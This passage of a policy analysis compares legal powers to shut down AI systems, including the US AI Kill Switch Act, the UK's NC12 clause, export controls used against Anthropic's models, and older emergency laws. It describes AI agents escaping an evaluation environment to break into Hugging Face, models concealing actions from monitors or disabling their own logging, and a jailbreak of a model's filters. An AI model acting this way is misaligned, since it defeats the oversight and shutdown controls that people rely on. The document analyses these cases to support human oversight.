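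As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys a larger training run, so a future model could match today's best and still be exempt. The revenue condition is a more immediate problem. If a court took "such technology" to mean one particular model, a new model would be exempt until at least the calendar year after its release, because it would have no revenue from the previous year. New models are the most likely to surprise their developers. The Secretary could correct these faults in the required yearly updates to both definitions, but could not change the list of incidents that trigger the power.

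The list has four "covered incidents":

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own model weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training.

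None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults.

#### From the finding to the order

Before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and must determine that a covered incident "has occurred". A strong suspicion that one is about to happen is not enough. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the words "credible risk" appear in a separate provision about the shutdown equipment companies must have. When writing rules on that equipment, the Secretary must consider requiring graduated controls for use when there is evidence of such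 a risk.

Once an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which could range from suspending a few accounts to shutting down the whole system. The company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site.

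The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline for it. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order, unlike section 319 on public health emergencies.

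Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for breaking the bill's other rules. At that rate, a company that barely met the revenue condition would lose a year's AI revenue in 25 days. But the bill also excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could excuse a company whose off switch failed when the Secretary ordered the company to use it. Excusing paperwork errors would be harmless, but the exception should not cover the shutdown equipment.

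The bill went to committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

### The UK's last-resort powers

Alex Sobel, the MP behind the British bill to ban superintelligence, also proposed new clause 12 (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven other MPs signed it, including Labour members, two Conservatives and one from Plaid Cymru. The clause, set out in the UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would let the government make regulations giving a Secretary of State the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems that data centres make available to the public or to essential services. The clause would not grant that power without those regulations.

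The minister would need "reasonable grounds to believe" three things:

1. Something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant network or information system, broadly one that essential services depend on.
2. An AI system caused or contributed to the compromise, whether it acted by itself or a person was using it.
3. The compromise poses a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

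This trigger requires a compromise that already exists and a forecast of catastrophe, but the catastrophe need not have happened. "Reasonable grounds" is a more useful standard than the American "determines", because a judge can ask what facts the minister had. The clause covers AI systems that people are using, so it would apply to a criminal gang that used AI to attack the electricity grid. The American bill, by contrast, is mainly about systems that do something their developers or operators did not intend.

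NC12 is weakest on what happens after the order. The minister must report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House, which is better than the American bill, which sets no deadline for its report. But the right to apply to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or award compensation, covers only a second set of powers, which the minister could use against anyone suspected of breaking the regulations. NC12 gives no special remedy against the original shutdown order, though a company could still seek judicial review, the usual way to challenge a minister's decision in court. Like the American bill, NC12 has no expiry date.

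NC12 also has no requirement of proportionality. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the Commons debate in which Sobel quoted the government's statement that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation". Closing one could therefore disrupt services that the clause is supposed to protect. The American bill at least requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when deciding what controls companies must have.

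#### The Lords version and the government's reply

MPs debated NC12 on June 16, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it. By late August, Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding had proposed a revised version, which appears in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The new version extended the duties from data centre operators to "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale. It also set a maximum sentence of two years in prison for failing to meet requirements such as installing shutdown equipment.

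The new sentencing provision moved the later subsections down by one, but the cross-references between them stayed the same. The duty to tell companies about their right to go to court therefore refers to the sentencing provision instead of the minister's powers. A judge might well correct such an obvious mistake, but it is still awkward because it affects the only part of the clause that protects the people subject to those powers.

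Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers were publicly calling for the power in early September. The government rejected it within days. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which the Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", because people could still develop or misuse the models elsewhere. The BBC considered the proposal unlikely to become law without government support.

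The government's argument is strong when a dangerous model runs in another country, but much weaker when an attack comes from a British data centre or British hospitals rely on a faulty AI system. Switching off the data centre or the faulty system would help even if the same model remained available abroad.

The government did support some emergency powers. Its own amendments, in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), would let a minister order an essential business, such as an energy company, to stop using a particular supplier's goods or services. The minister would only have to consider that a risk to national security "arises or could arise", and that the order was necessary and proportionate. This threshold is lower than NC12's, but the order would apply to the customer, and the supplier's system would keep running for everyone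 else.

In October, the government sought broader inspection powers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it tabled an amendment on October 19 to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed regulations to follow. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes a government clause from the same month that would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refused. Smith objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause, and that Britain depends on foreign developers who might respond by delaying the release of their models there. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications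 challenges* (2026).

### Whether NC12 defines superintelligence

ControlAI, the campaign group that worked on NC12 with Sobel, describes the clause in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* as defining superintelligence, and suggests that this could be the first such definition in law.

The text does not support the claim. NC12 has a subsection of definitions, but superintelligence is not in it. The word "superintelligent" appears only near the end, where the clause requires the minister to report to Parliament every six months on what might cause an AI emergency. One subject of these reports is the development of AI that could slip out of people's control, endanger the country's security without human direction and destabilise relations between states. The clause counts "systems described as" superintelligent among them. Superintelligent systems are therefore one example of a wider group. The clause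 leaves it to others to decide which systems deserve the description, so a court would find very little in it about the word's legal meaning.

The shutdown power does not depend on that passage. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, as saying that NC12 would help if the government had reason to believe someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. It would ensure that a minister reported on the subject. But a laboratory that was building such a system and had not compromised any network would not meet the first of the three conditions for a shutdown.

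Campaigners often describe a clause by its most ambitious phrase. Anyone judging a draft should check whether that phrase appears in the conditions for using the power, in the definitions those conditions rely on, or in a list of topics for a report.

### Four test cases

The table applies both texts to four cases. The break-in at Hugging Face is real, and the other three are hypothetical. The last column matters because a trigger can cover a case where the order would achieve nothing.

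| Case | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 | Would a shutdown help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during an evaluation | Probably excluded by "red-teaming or other structured testing" | Excluded, because there was no "catastrophic risk" and Hugging Face is probably not a "relevant" network | Yes, if it came before or during the attack |
| A model used only inside its developer hides its actions | Included by "concealment", if the developer is covered because of another product and the model was not in a test | Excluded, because there is no "compromise" and the model is not "made available to" the public or essential services | Yes |
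| Gradual disempowerment | Excluded, because the systems do what their developers and operators "intended" | Excluded, because there is no "security or operational compromise" | No |
| A freely downloadable model helps someone make a pathogen | Excluded until 10 people have died, and doubtful after that because the model must have "caused" the deaths | Excluded, because a pathogen is not a compromise of a "network and information system" | Hardly, because copies would keep running |

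#### The break-in at Hugging Face

Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack, which it described as the work of a model that "went rogue". The agents' behaviour matches the bill's list of incidents reasonably well, because they left the environment in which OpenAI had confined them and so arguably changed their safety restrictions without permission. But they did this during an evaluation, and the bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing.

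A government lawyer could reply that the test took place on OpenAI's computers, while the break-in took place on Hugging Face's. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports the government here, because it requires "a controlled environment" and OpenAI had plainly lost control of this one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could say that the agents were working on a structured set of hacking tasks throughout. OpenAI probably has the better argument, and at best the Secretary would start an emergency with a dispute about the meaning of "testing".

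Another difficulty is that a loss-of-control scenario requires a goal that the developer did not intend, but the agents were pursuing the goal they had been given, a passing score on the test. The bill would be clearer if it also covered unauthorised methods of reaching an intended goal.

Reporting would have come too late in any case. A company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, so its deadline would have been August 4, long after the attack was over. An emergency power needs a much faster report, perhaps within a day, with details to follow.

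NC12 has no exclusion for testing, but its other conditions rule the case out. The damage fell far short of large-scale harm to life or essential services, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never offered to the public.

According to Lieu's office, the bill also addresses a second problem, the Department of Commerce's use of an export law against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. But the ability to hack is not one of the four incidents, so the Secretary could not have used the new power against either model unless it had hidden that ability or done something else on the list.

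#### A hidden problem inside the developer

The American bill does best on the second case, in which a company uses an unreleased model to write code and the model disables the logging of some of its own actions. Nobody is hurt and no money is lost, but the model has concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism, so the Secretary could order the company to suspend the model.

The company must still be a covered entity, but an unreleased model has no outside users or revenue from them. The best reading is that a company qualifies through the products it sells, and that the power then extends to any covered technology it has. A company that sold nothing until it had built a very powerful system would not qualify. The Secretary could change this by rule, and probably should, because such a company would have no customers to notice a problem.

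The exclusion for testing also matters here because developers mostly discover concealment by looking for it in tests. The unreleased models that worried employees at Anthropic and OpenAI in November had proved hard to control in internal tests, so those results would not have triggered the emergency powers either.

Under NC12, a model that only its developer uses is not "made available" to enough people. The Lords version partly removes this obstacle, since it also counts AI systems "operating from data centres". The minister would still need to show that the model had compromised a relevant network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The minister might easily prove the compromise if the model had tampered with the computers in a large British data centre, because the bill treats the largest data centres as essential services themselves. Proving the catastrophic risk would be much harder.

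#### Gradual disempowerment

Both texts exclude a slow loss of human influence because it involves no malfunction. Companies replace their staff with AI systems because they want to, and the systems work. No official could name the incident or the compromised network. Even the six-monthly reports under NC12 would not cover it, because they deal only with the causes of security and operational emergencies.

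This exclusion is right because an official who could declare an emergency over gradual economic change could do so at almost any time, and switching off one system would not reverse the change. The exclusion becomes a fault only if people assume that a kill-switch law has dealt with every existential risk from AI. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, who supports the American bill, said that more work was needed on the risk of human extinction.

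#### A model that anyone can download

In the last case, a developer publishes a model's weights, and someone uses a copy at home to help make a pathogen. Before the person releases the pathogen, no covered incident has occurred. If the person released it and 10 people died, the Secretary would have to argue that the model had caused their deaths. It would be easier to meet SB 53's test, which is that the developer's work "materially contribute".

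"Unintended" is also ambiguous here. The developer did not intend the attack, but the person running the model did. The bill refers to conduct that is "unintended by a developer or operator", so the developer's lack of intent may be enough.

The developer might not be covered either. A download is not obviously similar to a hosted service, and a free model may earn far less than $500 million. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider how developers release their weights when updating the definitions, so a later rule could include such developers. Even then, an order would stop only the developer's own service, which the attacker would not need.

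NC12 does not cover this case, even though the expected deaths would easily meet its third condition, severe harm to human life. The harm has to come from a compromised computer system, and here it comes from a disease. That limit makes sense in a cybersecurity bill, which was the bill Parliament had before it, but a drafter who wants to cover biological weapons needs a different bill.

Adding pathogens to either list would accomplish little. Once a model is available to download, the useful emergency powers are those that control laboratory supplies and disease outbreaks. A government would have to use any power over the model itself before its release, based on evidence of what the model can do.

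### Harm already done, or warning signs

Lieu and Moran's clause is easy to trigger, even though it requires that an incident "has occurred". Three of its four incidents require no harm, and some could be trivial. For example, a coding assistant that changed its own permission settings to finish a job sooner would have altered a safety restriction without authorisation. The Secretary could then issue an order to a company whose product millions of people use, limited only by the requirement that the order be proportionate. Sobel's clause has the opposite weakness, since it requires both a compromised network and a likely catastrophe. By the time a minister could show both, the best moment to intervene might have passed.

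A trigger can also depend only on what a system can do. Lord Clement-Jones proposed letting the UK's AI Security Institute inspect any frontier system whose capabilities posed a "material risk" to essential networks, and suspend it if it failed safety standards. Another Lords amendment, led by Baroness Kidron, would have required the institute to approve AI services before anyone could use them in Britain. Developers would have had to show that their systems could not do certain things, such as evade shutdown. No test can prove that a system will never do something, so the second proposal could have blocked almost any capable model.

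The best trigger would require more evidence for more restrictive measures. A test result that suggests concealment should be enough for an inspection or an order to preserve records. Confirmed concealment in ordinary use could justify restricting the system for a few days. For a full shutdown, the official should also have to show that serious harm is reasonably likely, as in NC12. The American bill already has graduated measures, but it requires the same finding for all of them.

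### A fixed list, or discretion

A list of incidents tells companies in advance what could lead to an order and gives courts something definite to check. But it can only include failures people have already thought of. Lieu and Moran partly avoid this by making their examples of loss of control illustrative, so a new kind of failure could still count. However, this leaves the outer limit of the definition, a goal that nobody intended, vague.

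Sobel's clause leaves more to later decisions. Parliament would set the three conditions, but ministers would write the regulations, including the duties whose breach is a crime. The minister could also take "any other action necessary", a phrase that could authorise almost anything, against a company that had broken those duties or might be about to.

It is safer to give officials discretion over emergency measures than over the trigger for using them. No legislature can predict whether a particular failure will require slowing a system down or cutting off its internet access, and an official who chooses badly can adjust the order the next day. But an official who can also decide what counts as an emergency has no real limit on their power. If a new danger falls outside the law's list of emergencies, the legislature can amend the list, or let the official act for a few days while a court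 or legislative committee considers the case.

### One minister, or several

The American Secretary must consult two other senior officials but can act without their agreement. Consultation brings in information that a homeland security department may lack, such as intelligence about whether a foreign state is behind an incident. NC12 does not require any consultation.

Giving a power to more ministers can also make it easier to use. One of the British government's amendments would let the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office, exercise the same national security powers as a Secretary of State. Either could then act without the other, which helps if one is unavailable but does not provide a check on the power's use.

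Requiring two ministers to agree would be a real check, but it would cause some delay. The delay would be tolerable for a full shutdown if one minister could first impose a short restriction alone. However, both ministers usually answer to the same president or prime minister, so their agreement is weak protection if that leader misuses the power.

### Closing the testing gap

The exclusion for testing is the fault that most needs correcting, because it probably leaves out the incident that the American bill's sponsors had in mind. Removing it altogether would be a mistake. Red-teamers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and a company that faced an emergency order each time they succeeded would have a reason to test less. The exclusion should end when the behaviour leaves the test. A drafter could add a fifth incident:

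> A covered technology gains unauthorised access to a computer system outside the environment its developer or operator set for the task, even if the conduct began during red-teaming or other structured testing.

This wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face without any argument about the agents' goals. It would also have required a report by mid-June, about a month before the break-in, on the internet access that one of OpenAI's teams noticed in late May.

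The drawback is that the definition covers many minor cases. An agent that downloaded software from an unapproved website during a test would meet it, and a company that runs tens of thousands of agents might have to report such incidents every week. Officials could miss a serious report among the trivial ones. Companies might also describe their test environments so broadly that almost nothing would be outside them.

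A narrower version could cover only someone else's computers that the system entered by bypassing a security measure. That would exclude the unapproved download and still include the break-in, but it might exclude what OpenAI's team saw in May. The broader wording is therefore better for the duty to report, and the narrower wording is better for the power to order a shutdown.

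## Using emergency powers that governments already have

Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor NC12 has become law, but in June 2026 the US government used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to take two frontier models offline. Governments also have general emergency powers for wars, disasters and threats from other countries. Legislators wrote most of these powers for dangers other than AI, so each requires officials to establish something that may have little to do with how dangerous an AI system is.

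### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small group of trusted partners, who could use it to defend their own systems against hackers. Fable 5 was the public version, with automated filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around the filters, and the government heard about it.

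On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The requirement applied "until further notice" (News Times, 2026), and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking it (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

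Lutnick did not order Anthropic to shut the models down, and Americans could legally have kept using them. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department can send one without publishing a draft or asking for comments. It has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. No earlier letter had covered all foreigners worldwide.

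#### The disputed facts

An official told Axios that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, but the company had not agreed (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, Axios, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

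Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a very different account. It says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the few weaknesses found were minor and already known. According to an essay for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, Anthropic also says it got a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details.

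Anthropic later tested other models on the same problems, and several less capable ones found all the weaknesses that Fable 5 had found. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the weaknesses, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The security specialist Katie Moussouris, who read the research at Anthropic's request, concluded that the restrictions harmed American cybersecurity.

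The government has not published evidence that would answer this, but its general worry was reasonable. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and it expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that removes most of Fable 5's protection. The same is true of every developer's safeguards, however, so an official who could act on any jailbreak could act against any frontier model.

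#### How the order ended

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that nobody had explained how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns.

Four days later, a third letter removed the licence requirement for both models, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for testing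 and research.

### What the government had to find

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are "essential to national security". A separate regulation allows the government to require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

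Neither ground requires officials to find a catastrophic or existential risk. They do not have to show that anyone might die, that damage might reach a certain sum, or that people might lose control of a system. In the letter, Lutnick mentioned the risk from foreign military intelligence, but did not explain how intelligence agencies would use the models or what evidence he had. The first order to take a frontier model offline therefore had to meet a much lower threshold than an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires a listed incident to have already happened.

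Despite their low threshold, export controls are a poor substitute for a kill switch because they restrict who may have a technology, and a misaligned system could be dangerous even in the hands of people entitled to use it. If a model hid its actions from a developer whose staff were all American, the developer would not need a licence to keep running it. The worldwide shutdown in June happened only because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans. The company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. If it becomes able to sort users by nationality, the same order would leave the model available to more than 300 million people.

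The limits on the power are weak too. The order had no expiry date, and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that no other department had to review it. He said the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global (2026)). The 2018 Act also exempts export-control decisions from the law people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court, though courts can still consider whether an official exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

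Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18. They asked who had tested the model, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would persuade the department to lift the order and who would decide. A well-drafted emergency clause would have answered most of the questions in advance. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) reproduces the letter, whose signatories included Ted Lieu, later a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

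### Whether the order was legal

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for the government. Export controls have always covered software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access before settling the technical argument.

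Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal framework "facially plausible" and suggests how it might apply. The regulations control information needed to develop or use certain items, including tools for cyberattacks, so an answer from Fable 5 that helped someone use such a tool might itself be a controlled export. But Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, and he did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help to build.

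The main objection is that using a model over the internet is not an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software did not count as an export if it transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that legislators thought the government lacked this power, although they sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

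The rules for foreigners inside the United States create a further problem. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national there can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if the technology is actually released, and BIS decided in 2016 that potential access is not enough. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has complained of this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, which is also possible but difficult. The deemed-export rule does not cover the runnable version, so the possibility of distillation probably does not make access to a model a deemed export either.

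The order's breadth is also hard to defend. The military-intelligence rule covers particular countries, but the order applied equally to a nurse in Canada. On the other ground, the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before it controls an emerging technology. Kessler replied in July about "is informed" letters in general, but did not explain why that process would not apply.

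The government probably could stop Anthropic from giving the model's weights to foreign employees, because the weights are the technology itself, but its power to cut off ordinary users abroad is doubtful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web (2026)). The government withdrew the order a week later, which left the court with much less to decide.

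Anthropic itself did not sue over the order. Complying and negotiating restored its products in less than three weeks, while a lawsuit might have taken months. In an earlier dispute with the Pentagon, the government designated the company a "supply chain risk" in late February and early March, after Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of its models. The ruling on that designation came months later, when the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's supporting record as "slim". Courts can test the evidence for an order like this, but a company that depends on one product may not be able to wait for a ruling.

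### A power that works as a threat

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system in which developers could show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out "mandatory governmental licensing". Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved it.

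After June 12, other companies had a strong reason to volunteer. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on June 26. The government approved a wider release in July. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In October, the senior Pentagon official Emil Michael also argued that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

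Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law from Congress. The think tank often criticises the Trump administration, but it accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that another administration might have acted similarly. It mainly objects to the secrecy. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration reportedly finished the detailed rules for its voluntary system in August but had still not published them in mid-October. Without seeing the rules, a company cannot tell whether officials are treating it like its competitors.

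Commerce has since made one general rule about remote access, but it covers chips, not models. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) announced on November 15 that the rule would stop customers from avoiding chip controls by renting the same chips in another country. As the title shows, the US government now uses "super intelligence" to describe advanced chips that are already on sale, so a law that used the term without defining it could cover far more than its drafters intended.

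Export controls are also of little use once a developer has published a model's weights. The regulations exempt widely published software, and Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer has by then lost control of the weights.

### Other powers in the United States

#### National emergencies and foreign threats

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare a national emergency but does not define the term, so a declaration over AI would be easy to make. But a declaration only lets the government use powers that Congress has granted in other statutes, and the president must specify which ones it will use. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than four decades. Congress can end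 an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019.

The most important statute that an emergency declaration makes available is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president can then block transactions that involve foreign property or foreign nationals. The Act would suit a threat from a Chinese developer's dangerous model, or from a foreign spy agency that had stolen an American model. It would fit badly if an American company lost control of its own system in California, because the source of the threat would be inside the United States.

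IEEPA also prohibits controls on "informational materials", such as films and publications. Partly because of this rule, courts in 2020 blocked Trump's attempt to use the Act against the video app TikTok. An AI company could argue that its model's answers are informational too, and Legion made a similar argument in its suit. For these reasons, *Harvard Law Review*'s essay finds IEEPA an even weaker basis for the June order than export law.

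The older Communications Act of 1934 goes further. It allows the government to close any "facility or station for wire communication" if the president proclaims a war or a threat of war. A data centre connected to the internet might count as one, but a president would have to interpret the war condition very broadly to cover a software failure.

#### Production and disaster relief

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders before others, and allocate materials, services and facilities, as he considers necessary or appropriate "to promote the national defense", which includes protecting critical infrastructure. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so any plan that relies on them has to allow for a lapse.

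The Act is more useful for obtaining resources than for stopping activities. It would help a government that needed computing power to respond to an attack, and it could also help to gather evidence. In 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the Act's information powers to make developers report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. A government might try to stop a model by allocating its data centre to somebody else, but the Act restricts control over the civilian market, and a court might see the reallocation as a disguised shutdown.

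Officials can also use the Act to weaken safeguards. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) alleges that the Pentagon threatened in February to use the Act to force the company to allow unlimited use of its model Claude.

The Stafford Act of 1988 funds federal disaster relief. Its definition of an emergency includes any occasion when states need federal help "to lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe". That wording is broad enough to cover an AI-driven attack on the electricity grid, and it applies before a disaster has happened. The definition of a "major disaster", which brings more money, is narrower and covers only natural catastrophes and, regardless of cause, fires, floods and explosions. A state's governor usually has to request help first. The Act provides money, supplies and staff that would help people survive and recover from an AI disaster, but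 it does not allow anyone to give orders to the company whose system caused it.

#### Keeping state governments running

Thirty-five state constitutions have a clause, based on a federal template from the Cold War, to keep government working after a disaster. These clauses let legislatures fill vacant offices quickly and set aside some normal procedures. They usually apply to disasters caused by "enemy attack". A foreign state's AI-assisted cyberattack might qualify, but a misaligned American system probably would not count as an enemy. Washington State's voters avoided this problem in 2019 by adding "catastrophic incidents" to their clause. Legislatures have rarely used these powers, so courts have not settled what the words mean.

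#### Finding out in time

None of these powers helps if officials do not know that anything is wrong. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the US government would cope with three emergencies: a loss of control, the theft of a powerful model, and a jailbreak that helped someone make a biological weapon. In their first scenario, a company lets an AI system automate much of its research even though its safety staff cannot tell whether the system is deceiving them. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to tell.

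The paper recommends a staffed hotline, regular interviews with developers' employees, and inspectors who work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear power plants. It also calls for drills and for plans that specify in advance what would trigger them. The paper's scenario is invented, but the same weakness appeared when OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Until it did, no federal official could have acted on that fact, whatever powers the law provided.

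### The United Kingdom's Civil Contingencies Act

Britain already has a general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, that could probably apply to an AI system. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens "serious damage to human welfare" or to the environment in the UK, or a war or act of terrorism that threatens serious damage to the UK's security. Damage to human welfare counts only if it involves a listed harm, such as death, illness, damage to property, or disruption to supplies of money, food, water or energy, or to communications, transport or health services.

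The definition does not depend on the cause. An AI system that shut down hospitals or the electricity grid could meet it whether the system was misaligned or a criminal was using it. An AI-designed disease, which NC12 would miss, could also meet it. Gradual disempowerment would not meet it unless it also caused one of the listed harms.

Ministers can make emergency regulations only if an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur", the need is urgent, and existing law may be too slow or too weak. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including take or destroy property, as long as the measures are proportionate. In principle, ministers could use them to order a British data centre to be switched off. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make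 new ones. These limits are much stricter than those on the American export order.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues that the government is poorly equipped for an AI emergency. It considers the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 too slow and its threshold too high, and wants the government to have specific powers to make developers share information and to restrict access to a dangerous model. In 2024, it also called for a national system for reporting AI incidents.

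The complaint about speed is the weakest, because a minister can act before Parliament has voted. The complaint about the threshold is fairer. If testers found that a model could probably escape its developer's control, ministers could not easily say that an emergency was "about to occur", even though that might be the best time to act. The most serious problem is that the Act gives ministers no routine way to inspect an AI company before an emergency, so they might not know which system to switch off. The inspection clause that the government proposed in October 2026 would partly fix this.

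Enforcement is another weakness. Someone who breaks emergency regulations faces no more than three months in prison, compared with two years in the Lords version of NC12. The regulations also apply only in the UK, so they would not help much against a model running in Virginia.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's power resembles a product recall more than a state of emergency. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, may ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

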